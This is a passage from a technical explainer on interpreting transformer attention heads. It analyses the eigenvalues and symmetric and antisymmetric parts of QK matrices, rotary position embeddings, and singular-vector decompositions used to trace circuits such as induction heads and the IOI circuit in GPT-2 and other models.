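Swapping the two vectors leaves the score from $S$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the score from $T$. Suppose the score is 3 when "cat" attends to "sat" and 1 when "sat" attends to "cat". The symmetric part $S$ contributes 2 to both scores, while the antisymmetric part $T$ contributes +1 to the first and −1 to the second. So $S$ measures how well two vectors match, and $T$ measures how much more one attends to the other than the reverse.

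All eigenvalues of $S$ are real, and all nonzero eigenvalues of $T$ are imaginary and come in pairs $\pm bi$. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ itself can be any mixture of real and complex numbers.

In a model that predicts the next token, later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so "direction" here refers to the roles of query and key, not to left and right in the text.

### What softmax ignores

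As with logits, adding the same number to all the scores that one query gives changes nothing after softmax, so a large eigenvalue can have no effect. Take

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose every stream vector has 1 as its first entry. A query $(1,1)$ gives the keys' stream vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ scores of 100 and 102. The attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and they would be the same if the eigenvalue 100 were 0. The whole pattern comes from the eigenvalue 1.

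For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights are not comparable across query vectors, and they know of no clearly right way to normalise them.

Softmax also complicates the split into matching and direction. Some heads prefer certain tokens whatever the query, as when they attend to the first token of a text by default. The score is then some number $u_j$ that depends only on the attended position, and it splits into

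$$u_j=\tfrac12(u_i+u_j)+\tfrac12(u_j-u_i)$$

The first term is symmetric and the second is antisymmetric. Since $u_i$ does not affect the softmax, each term contributes exactly half of the preference, although the head neither matches tokens nor compares their order.

### Previous-token attention as a rotation

Complex eigenvalues can arise when a head attends by position. In a model that adds a position vector $p_j$ to each embedding $e_j$, the score in the first layer has four terms:

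$$s_{ij}=e_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j+e_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j+p_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_j+p_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j$$

In this example, we keep only the last term and place the position vectors on a unit circle, each 45 degrees further round than the one before. $W_{QK}$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, so it moves $p_j$ to $p_{j+1}$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between $p_i$ and $p_{j+1}$. That angle is zero when $j=i-1$, so the head attends most to the previous token.

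| Attended position | Score | From $S$ | From $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| One back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two back | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Three back | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the matrix is ten times larger, the previous token receives about 90% of the attention. Previous-token attention here needs both the symmetric part, which alone would favour the current token, and the antisymmetric part, which alone would favour the token two back.

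The eigenvalues of this rotation are $0.71\pm0.71i$. The copying score's formula gives 0.71, which would suggest copying if this were an OV matrix. With a rotation of 90 degrees, the head would attend two tokens back and the score would be 0, and with 135 degrees it would attend three back and the score would be −0.71. The sign depends on how far apart the position vectors lie on the circle, so a negative score here doesn't mean that the head suppresses anything.

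Elhage and colleagues describe this as a way for a one-layer model to attend at a fixed distance if its position vectors follow sine waves. With a single circle, the ninth position would coincide with the first, so a longer text needs several circles with different step sizes.

### Positive eigenvalues in induction heads

The eigenvalue test is most informative when theory predicts that a QK matrix should match identical tokens. Induction heads are such a case. They match the current token with the previous-token head's output, so the relevant matrix from tokens to scores is

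$$W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E$$

The diagonal entries of the QK matrix are the scores for identical tokens, so positive eigenvalues indicate matching on average, just as positive eigenvalues of an OV matrix indicate copying on average.

Elhage and colleagues plotted each head of their two-layer model, with the positivity of these QK eigenvalues on one axis and that of the OV eigenvalues on the other. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, but concluded that this did not make the test circular, because large composition does not imply positive eigenvalues.

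The exceptions to the copying score also apply here. For example, a matrix whose entries are all 1 gives every position the same attention.

### Half the eigenvalues of the symmetric part are always negative

Counting the negative eigenvalues of $S$ cannot show whether a head avoids or suppresses similar tokens. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) proves that, for a stream of $N$ dimensions and a head of size $n$, the symmetric part $S$ has exactly $n$ positive eigenvalues, $n$ negative eigenvalues and $N-2n$ zeros, provided that the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all linearly independent. Almost all choices of weights meet this condition if $n \le N/2$.

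One can see why by scoring a vector $x$ against itself. Let $q=W_Qx$ and $k=W_Kx$. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, so

$$x^{\top}S\,x=q\cdot k=\tfrac14\lVert q+k\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert q-k\rVert^2$$

If the rows are independent, the $n$ entries of $q+k$ and the $n$ entries of $q-k$ can all vary freely, so the score is a combination of $n$ positive and $n$ negative squares. By Sylvester's law of inertia, these counts do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so there are also $n$ positive and $n$ negative eigenvalues.

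O'Desky found this balance in all 9,512 heads of fourteen models, which together cover head sizes of 64, 80 and 128 and three ways of encoding position. Migliarini had earlier reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative in one GPT-2 head and suggested that this made the head suppress itself. O'Desky points out that the matrix has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, and that Migliarini counted only the 64 largest in magnitude.

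The theorem concerns $S$, not $W_{QK}$ itself, whose nonzero eigenvalues can all be positive. It therefore doesn't affect the test for induction heads.

The eigenvalues' magnitudes are still informative. Consider a head of size 1 with $W_Q=(1,\,0)$ and $W_K=(1,\,0.1)$. The eigenvalues of $S$ are 1.0025 and −0.0025. The second is negative, as the theorem requires, but so close to zero that the head behaves almost like a pure matching head.

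O'Desky classified heads by comparing the magnitudes on the positive and negative sides. The positive side was clearly stronger in 57% of heads, the negative in 14%, and the two were nearly equal in 28%. The proportions vary between models, with the negative side stronger in 29% of heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.3% in OPT-350M.

A head whose negative QK eigenvalues outweigh its positive ones tends to give low scores to vectors similar to its query, so it attends elsewhere. Whether the head suppresses a token's logit depends on its OV matrix. O'Desky cautions that such eigenvalue measures alone do not identify what a head computes.

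### Comparing trained heads with random ones

The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a random QK matrix have nearly equal squared norms, so its *antisymmetric share*, $\lVert T\rVert/\lVert W_{QK}\rVert$, is about $1/\sqrt2=0.707$. A share of 0.6 is below this random value, so it indicates a tilt towards matching rather than strong directionality. The share also cannot distinguish the 45-degree rotation from random weights, because that rotation's share is exactly $1/\sqrt2$.

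O'Desky found that between 76% and 99% of heads in the fourteen trained models had a stronger symmetric part than the random baseline.

Part of the variation comes from the training task. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) compares models that predict the next token with models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It shows that each pair of tokens changes $W_{QK}$ during training by a multiple of $x_ix_j^{\top}$. In a model like BERT, the same pair can also contribute a similar multiple of $x_jx_i^{\top}$, and the sum of the two terms is nearly symmetric. In a model that only predicts the next token, the second term is missing.

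Their symmetry score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, 0 for a random one and −1 for an antisymmetric one. Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which does not fit this range. The median score across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.00 for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Saponati and colleagues also found that in next-token models, a few columns of $W_{QK}$ tend to have much larger norms than the rest. Each column multiplies one entry of the attended position's vector, so a few dimensions on the key side have a disproportionate influence on the scores. BERT-style models tend to show this column dominance less, but the smallest BERT model shows it more strongly than Llama-3-8B.

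In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split the attention scores themselves into a symmetric part, which they call "filtering", and an antisymmetric part, which they call "routing". They did this on six short texts for 1,776 heads in five models. The antisymmetric part was larger in only 48 of the 720 heads of GPT-2 Large and 17 of the 384 heads of Pythia-410M. A constant added to all scores counts as symmetric but doesn't change the softmax output, so this comparison may exaggerate the importance of matching.

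Removing each part gives more direct evidence. When Jamil and Kapadia removed the antisymmetric part from every head of GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose from 14.1 to 985. Removing the symmetric part instead, which handles matching, did more damage, raising perplexity to 12,034.

They also report that every head's score matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, and describe the heads as dynamically unstable. Random matrices nearly always have such an eigenvalue too. Instability implies growth when a matrix is applied repeatedly, but a head applies its scores only once, through softmax, so this growth does not occur.

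### Symmetry and head type in GPT-2

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) tested whether these properties of a QK matrix correspond to what a head does. For a random baseline, Li kept each matrix's singular values and randomised its directions. In GPT-2 small, 141 of the 144 heads differed from this baseline by more than two standard deviations, either in antisymmetric share or in a measure based on complex eigenvalues.

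Li then correlated the spectra with behavioural scores for previous-token heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token). The table gives rank correlations over all 144 heads.

| Property of the QK matrix | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Share of eigenvalue magnitude that is positive | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

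As expected, previous-token heads tend to be directional and duplicate-token heads tend to match. The result for induction heads contradicted Li's preregistered prediction that they would be directional.

K-composition explains the result, because the previous-token head has already copied information about each token to the next position and the induction head only has to match tokens. Li checked this in GPT-2 by measuring how strongly the QK matrices of three induction heads overlap with the OV matrices of all earlier heads. The previous-token head L4H11 ranked first for all three. In Pythia-410M, a previous-token head also ranked first for the three induction heads tested.

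The antisymmetric share did not correlate significantly with copying by the OV matrix, which is consistent with the QK matrix determining where a head reads and the OV matrix separately determining what it writes.

Li next replaced each head's QK matrix with either its symmetric or its antisymmetric part, one head at a time. The increases in loss on ordinary text, summed over all heads, were 2.60 without the symmetric part and 0.39 without the antisymmetric part, a ratio of 6.7. Removing the antisymmetric part from a single head never raised the loss by more than 0.02.

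On repeated sequences, removing the antisymmetric part had a large effect on two heads, raising the loss from 0.21 to 1.77 for the induction head L5H1 and by about half for L4H11. It had little effect on two other well-known induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would be affected. The correlations in the table therefore describe types of head, but they cannot replace ablation for finding the heads responsible for a behaviour.

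### Rotary embeddings: a different matrix at each distance

GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to its embeddings, but most newer models use *rotary position embeddings*, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and in the standard version the slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

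Let $R$ be the rotation for one step. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ then depends on the distance between them:

$$s_{ij}=(R^{i}W_Qx_i)^{\top}(R^{j}W_Kx_j)=x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}R^{\,j-i}W_K\,x_j$$

So the head has a different QK matrix at each distance. Researchers usually analyse the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which is exact only when a token attends to itself. O'Desky's theorem holds at every distance because rotating the keys leaves the rows independent.

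A head with a single pair shows how much the distance matters. Let $W_K$ be the identity and $W_Q=R^{-1}$, with $R$ a rotation by 1 radian. The QK matrix for a token $d$ positions back is then a rotation by $1-d$ radians. Suppose every token has the same unit stream vector, so that only position distinguishes them.

| Distance back | Eigenvalues of the QK matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 ± 0.84i | 0.54 |
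| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 ± 0.84i | 0.54 |
| 3 | −0.42 ± 0.91i | −0.42 |

This is a previous-token head. Its matrix is symmetric at the distance where it attends most, but complex at distance 0, where one normally computes the eigenvalues.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can make such a pattern as sharp as desired, and that a head with no position encoding cannot, because it must give equal scores to repeated copies of a token. In Gemma 7B, they found heads attending to the previous token or the current token that closely follow this construction and rely on the fastest pairs. Overall, however, the model uses the slowest pairs most. These hardly turn over short distances, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that they match tokens by meaning.

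One more step shows where a rotary head's sense of direction comes from. For a pair that turns by $\theta$ radians per token, with query $(q_1,q_2)$ and key $(k_1,k_2)$ before rotation, the score at distance $d$ is

$$\cos(d\theta)\,(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)+\sin(d\theta)\,(q_1k_2-q_2k_1)$$

The cosine term is the same for a token $d$ positions back and one $d$ positions ahead, but the sine term, which Li calls the rotary phase, changes sign. At distance 0 the sine is zero, so $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ contains only the cosine terms. A head can therefore have a symmetric matrix at distance 0 and still distinguish earlier tokens from later ones.

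### Three position schemes in seven models

To compare position schemes, Li measured how much of a QK matrix's spectrum is imaginary:

$$D=\frac{\sum_r|\operatorname{Im}\lambda_r|}{\sum_r|\lambda_r|}$$

The 45-degree rotation has $D=0.71$, a symmetric matrix has $D=0$, and Li's random baseline for GPT-2 is 0.61. In each of seven models, Li took the five heads that attend most strongly to the previous token and ranked their $D$ among all the model's heads. One of the models, BLOOM-1b1, uses ALiBi, which keeps position out of the QK matrix and subtracts a fixed distance penalty from each attention score.

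| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary, 25% of each head | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% of each head | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, whole head | 79 |

All three rotary models rank above all four others, whether one takes the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 heads. The probability of this split occurring by chance is 1 in 35 ($p=0.029$), the lowest possible with seven models. The sample includes only one ALiBi model and one fully rotary model, so more model families would strengthen the evidence.

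These heads rank high because their $D$ stays near 0.61, while that of the median head in a rotary model falls to between 0.40 and 0.45. Their ranks don't mean that they are more rotational than random weights. The contrast also disappears in correlations over all heads. Once Li controlled for the antisymmetric share, $D$ correlated with previous-token attention at +0.35 in both OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410M, because the many heads that hardly attend to the previous token dominate the calculation.

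With learned position vectors, a head can attend to the previous token without any rotation. Suppose each position vector has two entries that move round the circle by 45 degrees per token and a third that alternates between 1 and −1. Let the QK matrix be diagonal, with entries 1, 1 and −0.5. The scores are 0.5 for the head's own position, 1.21 for the previous one and −0.5 for the one before that. The next position would also score 1.21, but the model cannot attend to future tokens. The matrix is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real, yet over a short text the head attends mainly to the previous token.

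To test whether the rotary phase explains the pattern, Li added summaries of each head's phase as controls. In the three rotary models, this reduced the remaining association between $D$ and previous-token attention by 38% to 98%, or by 10% to 70% with a purely rank-based method. In the two Pythia models, the association still fell by an average of 31% to 38% when Li randomly re-paired the rotated dimensions. Much of the reduction therefore depends on which dimensions rotate rather than on how they are paired or how fast they turn.

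Removing the phase gives causal evidence. Li deleted the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated sequences. In each rotary model, the largest effect came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

| Model and head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, L5H2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B, L1H11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, L14H26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

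For 92% to 99% of heads, the loss changed by less than 0.01. Several other strong previous-token heads also showed almost no effect, possibly because other heads can perform the same function. A rotational spectrum can therefore help identify candidate heads in a rotary model, but most of them will not matter individually for a given behaviour.

### When the rotational pattern appears in training

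A head might start with a rotational spectrum and become a previous-token head because of it, or the spectrum might be a by-product of what the head learns. Li examined 22 training checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At the start, all heads were at the random baseline. In each model, the previous-token head then formed abruptly, and its behavioural score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000.

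Over the same steps, the share of phase in this head's rotary weights moved from the bottom 4% of the model's heads at step 512 to the top 10% at step 1,000. The wider contrast developed later, as the median $D$ of all heads fell from 0.61 to about 0.4 in one model and 0.45 in the other over the rest of training.

Li had also asked in advance whether the spectrum could predict which head would become the previous-token head, and it could not. At this resolution, the spectrum and the behaviour appear together, so the checkpoints cannot establish whether the head needs the rotational structure.

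### Training with part of the spectrum forbidden

To test necessity, Li trained two-layer models without MLP layers on sequences that require induction. In each sequence, every token had a randomly chosen successor that followed it 90% of the time. Some models used learned position vectors and others used rotary embeddings. Penalties during training pushed either the antisymmetric part of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ or the rotary phase almost to zero, with five runs for each condition.

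Every model eventually learned the task as well as the unconstrained ones, so neither the antisymmetric part nor the phase is strictly necessary. The constraints did slow learning, and several of Li's predictions about the delays failed:

- Removing the rotary phase did much less harm than predicted. Learning took about 1.4 times as long, and a previous-token head still formed, using only cosine terms.
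- Forcing symmetry on models with learned positions was the costliest constraint, contrary to prediction. Learning took 2.9 times as long, 1,740 steps instead of 600.
- Forcing symmetry at distance 0 on rotary models delayed learning by a factor of 1.7, again contrary to prediction. As Li had predicted, however, the previous-token head kept its full rotary phase and attended just as it did in unconstrained models.

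The second result is surprising because large models with learned positions end up with fairly symmetric previous-token heads. Li suggests that the symmetric solution is available but hard to find, and that large models reach it because they train on about a thousand times more data. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Jamil and Kapadia imposed the opposite restriction on models with 125 million parameters. They computed scores using an antisymmetric matrix minus a positive number on the diagonal, so two different positions could not match symmetrically. With layer normalisation, these models reached a perplexity of 31.1, compared with 27.9 for standard attention. So a model trained without the symmetric part from the start can largely compensate for its absence, even though removing it from the trained GPT-2 Large was very damaging.

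## Singular vectors: several functions in one head and signals between heads

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only scales, so eigenvalues are informative for heads that copy or match. Many heads instead read one kind of content and write another. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) suits these heads because it uses separate directions for reading and writing. It also divides a head into small parts that researchers use to trace which earlier heads a later head depends on.

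### A head as a sum of read-and-write pairs

The SVD rewrites an OV matrix as a sum:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $n$ is the head's size, 64 in GPT-2 small. The $v_k$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_k$. The *singular values* $\sigma_k$ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the residual stream with $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. A head of size 64 therefore acts like 64 heads of size 1 that share one attention pattern.

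For a QK matrix, each pair consists of a query direction and a key direction:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

A term is large only if the reading position has a large component along $u_k$ and the candidate position has one along $v_k$.

Eigenvectors and singular vectors can give quite different pictures of the same matrix. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

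The matrix has eigenvectors (1.73, 1) and (1.73, −1), with eigenvalues 1.73 and −1.73. Its copying score is 0, and it appears to preserve one mixture of the two coordinates and reverse another. The SVD shows that it reads the second coordinate and writes it to the first with strength 3, and does the opposite with strength 1. If the coordinates stand for two different features, the SVD gives the simpler description.

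A matrix does not determine its singular vectors uniquely. Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their term in the decomposition unchanged, so the choice of sign is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, one can apply the same rotation to their left and right vectors without changing the matrix. If the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix their vectors.

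Millidge and Black argued in 2022 that the singular vectors of weight matrices are often interpretable. They multiplied singular vectors from GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix and found that the highest-scoring tokens often belonged together. In one head, for example, one direction gave words for newspapers and another gave words for social media. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, note that this evidence covers OV and MLP matrices but not QK matrices. A coherent list of words also doesn't establish that the model uses the direction on a given text.

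### The composition score and its correction

To measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the two heads' matrices. Their *composition score* is

$$C=\frac{\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F}$$

where $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and the subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm. For V-composition, $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix. For K-composition it is the later head's QK matrix, and for Q-composition the transpose of that matrix. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

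Singular vectors make the score easier to interpret. Let the earlier head write along $u_j$ with strength $\tau_j$, and let the later head read along $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Then

$$C^2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\,\tau_j^2\,(v_i\cdot u_j)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\sum_j\tau_j^2}$$

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between all write directions and all read directions. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/768, which gives a score of about 0.036.

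The error in the 2021 paper occurred because the software reordered the factors before computing the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, it effectively computed the norm of $W_K\,W_OW_V\,W_Q^{\top}$ instead of $W_Q^{\top}W_K\,W_OW_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come from the later head.

This second product starts with the directions that the later head's query reads, passes them through the earlier head and ends in the later head's key. Its norm is large when the query matches the content that the earlier head moved, as in an induction head paired with a previous-token head. The faulty diagram therefore emphasised induction and filtered out other kinds of composition, so the corrected one shows more links.

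### Scoring one component at a time

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied the correct formula to GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use, because pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Averaging can hide a strong link. Suppose an earlier head has 64 components of equal strength, and one of them has a score of 0.5 with a later head while the others have 0.1. The score for the whole head is

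$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+63\cdot0.1^2}{64}}\approx0.12$$

This is hardly more than the 0.10 of a head with no special component.

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each rank-one component separately, focusing on *inhibition heads*, which keep a later name mover head, L9H9, from attending to the repeated name. Usually one component of each inhibition head stood out. For L8H6 it was component 8.6.2 (layer 8, head 6, component 2, all counted from 0), whose score with L9H9's query side was five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. In the duplicate-token head L3H0, two components stood out in V-composition with inhibition heads. Starting from a component of the inhibition head L7H9, the researchers then used the scores to identify much of the IOI circuit without running the model.

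To test whether these components matter, they set one singular value at a time to zero and ran the model on IOI sentences. Their *inhibition score* is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing each head's component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, although removing the one in L7H3 had little effect.

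The components with the largest singular values were not the important ones. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-composing component in each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, but it fell to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value.

They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one component's write direction, which removed everything the head had read from the sentence. With component 8.10.1, negative multiples made L9H9 avoid the first name and positive multiples made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The direction therefore encodes a position, "first" or "second", not a name's identity.

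A change in attention may not change the answer, so Merullo and colleagues also copied the inhibition components' values between minimally different sentences. On average, this removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, and it switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% of the difference and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases.

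The same directions affect another task, in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one missing, and must name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set the outputs of three inhibition components to many combinations of values. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made L9H9 attend to different positions in the list, but with about nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. With three objects, choosing values from the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This choice depended on the position of the correct answer, so the result shows what information the channel can carry but does not provide a way to make the model solve the task unaided.

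### Where single components fail

The method did not work for K-composition. Merullo and colleagues tested the previous-token head L4H11 with the induction head L5H5, and no component stood out. Li's comparison of whole matrices, described in the previous section, did rank L4H11 first among the earlier heads for three induction heads. A likely reason that no single component stood out is that an induction head must recognise any token, which takes many directions, whereas distinguishing "first" from "second" takes only one.

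A high composition score can also come from a channel that the task does not use. Component 0 of head L8H3 (8.3.0) had the strongest composition with L9H9's query side of all components in earlier heads, yet removing it lowered the inhibition score on IOI sentences by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to attend to plausible continuations. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier "book", compared with about 5% to a noun that did not fit the verb. When Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the component's direction to the residual stream, L9H9's attention to the token L8H3 had selected rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently, so the link between the two heads is plausible but not well established.

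### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, address a different weakness of the composition score. Because strong directions count for more, a few of them can dominate it. The *projection kernel* ignores singular values and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. Let $p_1,\dots,p_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the earlier head can write, and $q_1,\dots,q_m$ the same for everything the later head's query, key or value can read. Then

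$$\text{PK}=\sum_{i,j}(p_i\cdot q_j)^2$$

The result doesn't depend on which perpendicular vectors one chooses. It is 10 if the subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

In a two-layer model, the projection kernel gave high values to the links from both previous-token heads to the main induction head, while the composition score was high for only one. In GPT-2 small, the kernel also linked previous-token heads to induction heads, and the inhibition head L8H10 to a name mover and two backup name movers. Only one of its 20 strongest V-composition links joined two heads with known roles. The kernel therefore recovers K-composition that single components miss, but single components work better for V-composition.

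Over all pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself, but the drop also means that the choice of measure strongly affects which links a researcher would investigate.

The drawback of ignoring singular values is that a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. But a direction with a small singular value can still be important. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared the weights of pretrained transformers with random matrices and found clear departures from randomness among both the smallest and the largest singular values, which suggests that training shaped both.

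### Splitting the attention score on each input

Franco and Crovella object to relying on weights alone because the composition score is the same for every text, whereas they found that the directions a head uses depend on the input. Their method splits the attention score for one pair of tokens into 64 contributions, one per pair of singular vectors. To include the query and key biases, they append a 1 to every stream vector and add one row and one column to the QK matrix.

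Most contributions are small and roughly cancel. The method finds the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less and treats it as noise. The remaining contributions are the signal. Suppose the contributions are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, for a total score of 8. The last four add up to −1, and including the 3 would make the sum positive, so the signal is the 6 and the 3.

On 256 IOI prompts, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The counts were similarly small on ordinary text. The previous-token head L4H11 mainly used one pair of directions, and the inhibition head L8H6 mainly used about six pairs. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used many pairs, as expected for a head that must compare whole tokens. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, they used entirely different sets of directions.

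This split makes it possible to trace a circuit from a single forward pass:

1. Start with a head that gives more than half its attention to one token, other than the first token of the text, and find the signal directions.
2. Project the output of every earlier head onto those directions, at the reading position for the query side and at the attended position for the key side.
3. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
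4. Repeat the procedure for each of those heads that is itself attending strongly to one token.

When Franco and Crovella traced with all 64 directions instead of the signal, the known connections were hardly visible. Using the signal alone, they started from three name movers and recovered much of the IOI circuit. After they restricted this trace to its most frequent links, 52% of its heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and it included 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the other 48% may be real contributors that the earlier study missed.

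Interventions support most of the links. Subtracting a signal from the residual stream usually lowered the logit difference, and adding more of it raised the difference, even though the vectors before and after the intervention generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. There were exceptions, and the trace left out MLP layers.

Component 8.3.0 supports Franco and Crovella's objection, because we can infer little about IOI sentences from its strong composition. But analysing weights can find channels that a trace would miss because its prompts don't activate them. The composition scores pointed to a link between L8H3 and L9H9 that earlier studies had not identified. Merullo and colleagues still had to run the model on text to investigate what L8H3 does, because the weights did not reveal it.

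### Accounting for softmax

An attention score matters only in comparison with the scores of other tokens. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella therefore replace it with *relative attention*, the score of one token minus the average score of the others:

$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l\neq j}s_{il}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens available to the head. A token that receives more than $1/m$ of the attention has positive relative attention. Franco and Crovella then look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

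Relative attention is still a linear substitute for softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the actual attention weight in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They treat every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal and estimate how much each one raises the weight. They then remove the candidates, starting with the largest estimated effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. They also rotate the stream vectors to account for rotary embeddings, so one QK matrix per head is enough. Merullo and colleagues had been unable to compute Q- and K-composition scores for rotary models.

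On IOI prompts, the new traces averaged 154 links in GPT-2 small, down from 639, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. Most signals used a single singular direction.

To test whether the signals are interpretable, Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. Another model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The fit was significantly better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description can pass this test without being precise.

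### Several functions in one head

A head that contains many read-and-write pairs may do different things on different inputs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced IOI sentences in several languages and found that the circuits shared heads but often used language-specific signals. Attributing the behaviour to whole heads would not have shown this difference.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, search for such functions by training a mask. They decompose the matrices of every head and MLP layer and give each singular direction a weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, a direction with weight 1 receives its input from the original prompt, and one with weight 0 receives it from an altered prompt. QK matrices need different treatment because all their directions feed one softmax, so there the mask only scales each direction down. Training minimises

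$$\text{KL}\left(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{mask}}\right)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the original ones. The second favours masks that keep few directions.

On three tasks (IOI, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a year with a later one), a sparse set of directions closely reproduced the model's predictions. Name mover heads had several active directions that appeared to serve different subfunctions. In the pronoun task, some directions consistently pushed the logits towards "he" or "she", and scaling them changed the prediction, which is direct evidence of their function. The mask alone is weaker evidence, because it shows that a set of directions is enough to reproduce the behaviour but not that each direction performs a separate computation.

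*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a head's QK and OV matrices together and describes the head as a channel with two gates. Information passes from one token to another if the two tokens activate a matching pair of QK directions and the source token also activates a read direction of the OV matrix. This account simplifies how tokens compete for attention, because a source token that matches strongly can still receive little attention if another token scores higher.

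Cho and colleagues used this description to study which words supply information to other words. They measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. Words with a larger effect, such as the names of famous people, also tended to have larger projections onto OV read directions, so heads would write more of these words' content to other positions. They also used the singular vectors to describe heads automatically and to place them in a continuous space, which makes it possible to compare heads without assigning each to a named type.

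### Do singular vectors have to match the model's features?

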